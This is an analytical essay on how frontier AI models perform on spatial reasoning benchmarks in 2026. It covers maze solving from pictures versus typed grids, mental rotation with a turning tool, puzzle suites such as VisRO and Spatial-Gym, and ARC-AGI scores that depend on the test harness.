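Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, solved 79.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight of the mazes that were empty or nearly empty, but only seven of the other 92. It was right about whether a route exists for 74 of the 100 mazes, but 72 of them have a route, so always answering "yes" would have done about as well. GPT-5.4 without reasoning reported a route in 25 of the 28 mazes that have none. A medium reasoning budget reduced this to 6.

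The perfect score on nearly empty mazes doesn't prove that the GPT models see the maze correctly and fail only at planning, as Rodríguez Salgado claims, because those mazes have hardly any walls to misread. The scores with reasoning are better evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes when it could write before answering. Most vision-language models encode a picture once, before they start to write. If GPT-5.5 does too, its image tokens already contained the positions of the walls when it answered the same mazes without reasoning.

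### Replacing the picture with the correct grid

In its written reasoning, Claude transcribes the picture of a maze row by row, then looks for a route through the transcript, backing up when it hits a wall and trying another. The transcript is often wrong. Opus 4.6 read a 5 by 5 maze as 7 by 7, an 8 by 8 maze as 10 by 10, and a 9 by 9 maze as 11 by 11. It may have counted a frame around the maze as extra cells, which would add two to each dimension.

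To test search separately from reading the image, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as typed characters. On a low reasoning budget, Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from pictures and 90 from text. Sonnet 4.6, also on a low budget, solved 2 from pictures and 80 from text. With no reasoning budget, it solved 6 from pictures.

Opus 4.7 can evidently search a maze of this size, and most of its errors on pictures come from misreading them. If reading and searching succeed independently, it reads about a third of the pictures (31/90) well enough. This also explains why a medium budget didn't help it, since more searching through a wrong grid still gives a wrong route.

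The typed grid may also help the search a little, since the model no longer has to write out the grid itself. The experiment covered only Claude models, so it doesn't show where GPT-5.5 or Gemini go wrong on the mazes they still fail. The scores of 80 and 90 fit the results on typed grids from later in 2026, which were far better than those of the 2025 models.

Some newer models still misread images. In *TuringSpace* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max attempted a maze in which one of several gems can be reached. It reported a continuous light path to the middle gem where the picture has an unbroken dark wall. It looked again at a fresh screenshot, made the same mistake and chose that gem. On CVT-Bench, which tests models on questions about scenes from changed viewpoints, four of five models did better with structured text than with images.

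### The ten largest mazes

On the 20 by 20 mazes, GPT-5.5 with a medium budget answered 4 of 10 correctly. Three of those four have no route, so the correct answer was simply that none exists. The model solved one of the seven mazes that have a route.

Rodríguez Salgado attributes the drop to the model's output limit of 8,192 tokens, which he thinks is too small for a search of this length. But the model hit the limit in only two of the six failures. In another, it said a maze was impossible, although the maze has a 41-step route. In the remaining three, it gave the correct length of the shortest route, but the route itself was marked wrong.

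Some of those three routes may have been correct. The marking accepts only routes that the maze generator stored, and it stores at most 50 shortest routes per maze. Large mazes can easily have more. A route that crosses an open 2-by-2 block of cells from corner to corner can go round either side, so six such blocks give $2^6=64$ equally short routes. The score of 4 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model ran out of room to search.

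### Budgets and depth

Because written steps add depth, the theory predicts that they will help on problems that need many steps in sequence. The jump from 15 mazes to 92 fits this prediction but doesn't confirm that a lack of depth caused the failures.

The proofs concern mazes that grow without limit, but the core mazes have at most 169 cells. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula implies that 35 layers are enough to decide connectivity on a graph of that size. OpenAI hasn't published how many layers GPT-5.5 has, but it could well have at least 35.

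A network that lacked only depth should also solve short routes and fail on long ones, as the small networks of Ye and colleagues did at 9 or 27 steps. GPT-5.5 without reasoning failed on nearly all the mazes, solving only two in a group of 15 that ranged from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells, with a quarter of the cells walled. This looks more like a failure to learn to search within its layers than a lack of depth, perhaps because its training rewarded searching in writing. The answer format may add to the difficulty, because if the model fills in the fields in the order Rodríguez Salgado lists them, it has to state the route's length before writing any moves.

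### Is a written search spatial reasoning?

Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores on MazeBench are misleading. He writes that a person sees the route at a glance, while the models translate the picture into text and then search the text by brute force. The better models used between 1,096 tokens per solved maze (GPT-5.5 on a low budget) and 15,171 (Gemini 3 Flash). When he told GPT-5.4 not to make a grid and to trace the path by eye, it solved 17 of 20 mazes, against 19 with the ordinary prompt. Sonnet 4.6 made a grid despite the same instruction. In *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that language models learn "left of" as a pattern among words and lack an internal map of space that they could adjust as people do.

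One can reply that a correct general procedure is reasoning, whatever form it takes. Breadth-first search (the "BFS" of the paper's title) marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route in mazes of every size, which is what spatial generalisation requires. It also visits each cell at most once, so it is not brute force in the usual sense of listing all possible routes, which can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the maze.

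Models are also not alone in needing more work as a problem grows. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, cite a classic 1971 finding that people take longer to compare two solid shapes the further one must be turned to match the other. MazeBench includes no timings of people, so it does not test the claim that they need only seconds for a 20 by 20 maze. The quoted reasoning comes only from Claude, so the description of what the models do is less certain for the others.

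The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rodríguez Salgado is right that a maze score is weak evidence of whether a model perceives space as people do. Predicting how well the model will do on new mazes depends more on whether its procedure is general and whether it carries out that procedure without errors, and a single right answer isn't enough to determine that either.

Programs make it easy to see whether a solution is general or works only for one task. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a picture and an instruction, such as to solve a puzzle, and had them write a program that draws the solution as a video. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.92 out of 1 on 500 such tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.89 each, and the best video-generating model 0.67. Among 1,385 programs that solved their task, some analysed the picture and would also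 work on another puzzle of the same kind, while others only drew an answer the agent had already worked out. Neither kind scored consistently better. A program with a fixed answer doesn't prove that the agent lacks a general method, because the agent may have applied one before writing the program.

The objection is stronger for scenes that don't divide neatly into cells. A correct text version of a maze keeps all the information in it, but a solid object seen from an angle hides some of its parts, and a model has to infer them before it can describe the whole object in text.

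### Turning shapes with a tool

Hayashi and Hirata used a standard test of mental rotation. The model sees a stack of small cubes and three other stacks, and has to pick the one that can't be the original seen from another side. Guessing gives 33%. GPT-5.2 got 50% of the 40 problems right, Gemini 3.5 Pro got 40%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37.5%. People scored about 79% in the earlier study that introduced the test, which casts doubt on Hayashi and Hirata's remark that even a child could solve these problems without much difficulty.

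They then gave GPT-5.2 a tool that holds a three-dimensional model of each stack. GPT-5.2 could type a command such as "left:30" and get back a picture of the stack turned by 30 degrees. It could repeat this until two stacks looked the same, so it no longer had to imagine any rotation. The table shows the effect.

| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Turning the stacks step by step | 50% to 62.5% |
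| Turning them, with a hint to view the full circle | 52.5% |
| Resetting every stack to a standard view | 85% to 97.5% |

The reset command works so well because the two matching stacks share the same coordinates in the tool's files, so resetting them produces identical pictures and the model only has to spot the stack that differs. GPT-5.2 could therefore recognise two stacks as the same when they faced the same way, but it could not rotate them to match itself. It mostly used the tool to inspect the stacks from several sides, then reasoned in words about how many cubes were where. GPT-5.4 did no better with the step-by-step tool, scoring 45% to 52%.

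A simpler test points to the cause. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of the same object, the second rotated by 15 degrees, and asked for the direction and angle of the rotation. The model answered correctly for one of six directions. To rotate an object towards a target, a model has to recognise which way the object has turned.

Transformers can learn this skill. VGGT, the network that reconstructs scenes from several pictures, found the rotation between two views of a stack in 41 of 80 cases, while GPT-5.2 with the tool lined them up in 14. VGGT failed mostly on steep tilts and rolls, which Hayashi and Hirata attribute to its training on upright scenes. The comparison supports their conclusion that general models are weak at this because of how developers train them, not because of the transformer design.

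### Rotation and folding in late 2026

Part of this result no longer holds for the largest current models. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VisRO, a set of 24 kinds of picture puzzle, and tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 on it at their highest reasoning settings, without tools. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ordinary puzzles, then on a harder set with larger scenes or drawing styles held back from training. With about 60 puzzles per task, differences of less than ten points mean little.

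| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing route lengths in a maze | 78 / 62 | 63 / 35 | 50 / 22 |
| Recognising a rotated stack of cubes | 90 / 92 | 83 / 70 | 48 / 33 |
| Recognising a rotated flat figure | 100 / 100 | 82 / 68 | 98 / 98 |
| Folding a flat net into a cube | 98 / 82 | 82 / 42 | 65 / 5 |
| Finding the holes in unfolded paper | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 90 |
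| All 24 tasks | 93 / 81 | 88 / 73 | 71 / 49 |

Stacks at the highest ordinary difficulty contain 20 to 28 cubes, and those in the harder set contain 30 to 42. Astra's 90% and GPT-5.2's 50% come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly. Still, Astra clearly has whatever skill these puzzles require, and Opus 5.5 has much less of it.

How Astra solves rotation problems is an open question. A stack of cubes, like a maze, can be written as a list of whole numbers. A quarter turn about the vertical axis moves the cube at $(x,y,z)$ to $(-y,x,z)$, so a cube at (2, 1, 0) moves to (−1, 2, 0), and a model can work this out in writing for every cube. If Astra does this, it solves rotations the way GPT-5.5 solves mazes. The method would be harder to use on a rounded object turned by 30 degrees.

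Mazes remain one of the hardest tasks for all three models. Gemini scores 35% and Opus 22% on the harder mazes, close to the 30% or so that small, untrained models score on the ordinary ones, so both may be doing little better than guessing. In many of the questions, the model must rank several starting points by distance from a target, which requires finding several routes without a mistake.

Han and colleagues also trained small models on 100,000 examples of each of six tasks, including mazes. Their method lets the question influence the vision encoder and passes the picture through some of the encoder's layers up to three times. The 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2 solved 93% of the ordinary mazes with this method, more than Astra, and 88% when the picture passed through those layers only once. But on the harder puzzles across all six tasks, it averaged 44%, compared with 71%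 for Astra. It had learned the sizes and styles in its training data much better than the general rule.

Scores on mental rotation vary just as widely in *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026). The best of eight models, a version of Claude, answered 40% of the questions about 90-degree rotations correctly, and the weakest answered 3.5% correctly.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looks for spatial skill in the activations of Qwen3-VL-32B. It gives the model rotation problems described in words and removes a single direction from the activations. Accuracy on the easier problems fell from 78% to 23%, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it by 7 points on average. Part of the drop occurred because the model gave fewer usable answers within its token limit, finishing 77% of the problems before the change and 40% after. In the paper-folding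 test, accuracy and the share of finished answers both fell from 89% to 50%, so unfinished answers can explain the entire loss. The effect was more specific to the chosen direction on perspective-taking questions, where removing it lowered accuracy by 22 to 43 points across two models and removing random directions lowered it by at most 4.

### One move at a time

In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from solving puzzles as people usually do, step by step, watching the result and correcting themselves. In their Spatial-Gym, the solver draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an end point. The line must not cross itself and must obey rules printed in the cells, such as separating stones of different colours. People solved 98% of the puzzles. The best of eight open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B,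 solved 21.6% when it wrote the whole line at once, 16% when it chose one move at a time, and about 10% when it could also take moves back.

Choosing one move at a time helped only the weaker models, by up to 5.4 points, because the program offered them only legal moves. Kaesberg and colleagues suspect that working this way makes stronger models focus on the next move at the expense of the whole plan. Letting models undo moves raised the share of lines that reached the end, from 85% to 94% for GPT-OSS. However, the models used this option mainly to shorten their lines, even though the rules often require a detour.

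To solve these puzzles, a solver has to work out which cells remain connected on each side of the line and fit the rules to those regions. This is harder than finding a way to the end point. A program that always takes the shortest open route and ignores the rules reaches the end every time but solves only 6.4% of the puzzles. People took up to 13 times as long on hard puzzles as on easy ones.

Adding pictures lowered accuracy here too. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of the puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received the picture that people had seen. Written reasoning helped, as it did on MazeBench. Qwen 3 32B solved 10.6% of the puzzles with it and 2.2% without it.

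These are not frontier models, and larger ones do better in some interactive tests. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, small models beat a random walk only on the smallest mazes. In a few runs with twice the usual number of steps, GPT-5.5 escaped about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that two recent frontier models solved 18 of 100 mazes presented as pictures, and none that contained a switch. Route length affected their results much less than those of three earlier models, which solved 6 of 150. The recent models' main difficulty was discovering what the switch does.

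The ranking of models also depends on the test. In *SpaceAct* (2026), models act in three-dimensional scenes and see the result of each action. Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the tasks, Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%. The VisRO puzzles would suggest the reverse for Opus. One task was a maze inside an opaque block of 4 by 4 by 4 cells, in which gravity moves the piece. All nine models that finished their runs on this task failed it, and the researchers had abandoned Opus's run.

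### ARC in November 2026

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on ARC, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, according to ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026. ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles than the original set, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
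| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 earlier in the year, every frontier system scored below 1%, according to R&D World.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of this software. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard version and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard version. The results list doesn't show which version produced each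 score, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter score.

The reasoning budget mattered very differently in the two versions.

| Reasoning budget for GPT-6 Astra | Standard version | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra needed almost no reasoning budget. This is consistent with the MazeBench result, because even a model without a reasoning budget runs its network many times over a game's many turns, and the adapter lets it build on its earlier work. In the standard version, it may have to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes.

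In its notes for one game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player carries and the heading. A running record like this lets a chain of thought follow a walk of any length. With the adapter and a maximum budget, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, then added programs for combat and for the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the board. The people who provided the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.
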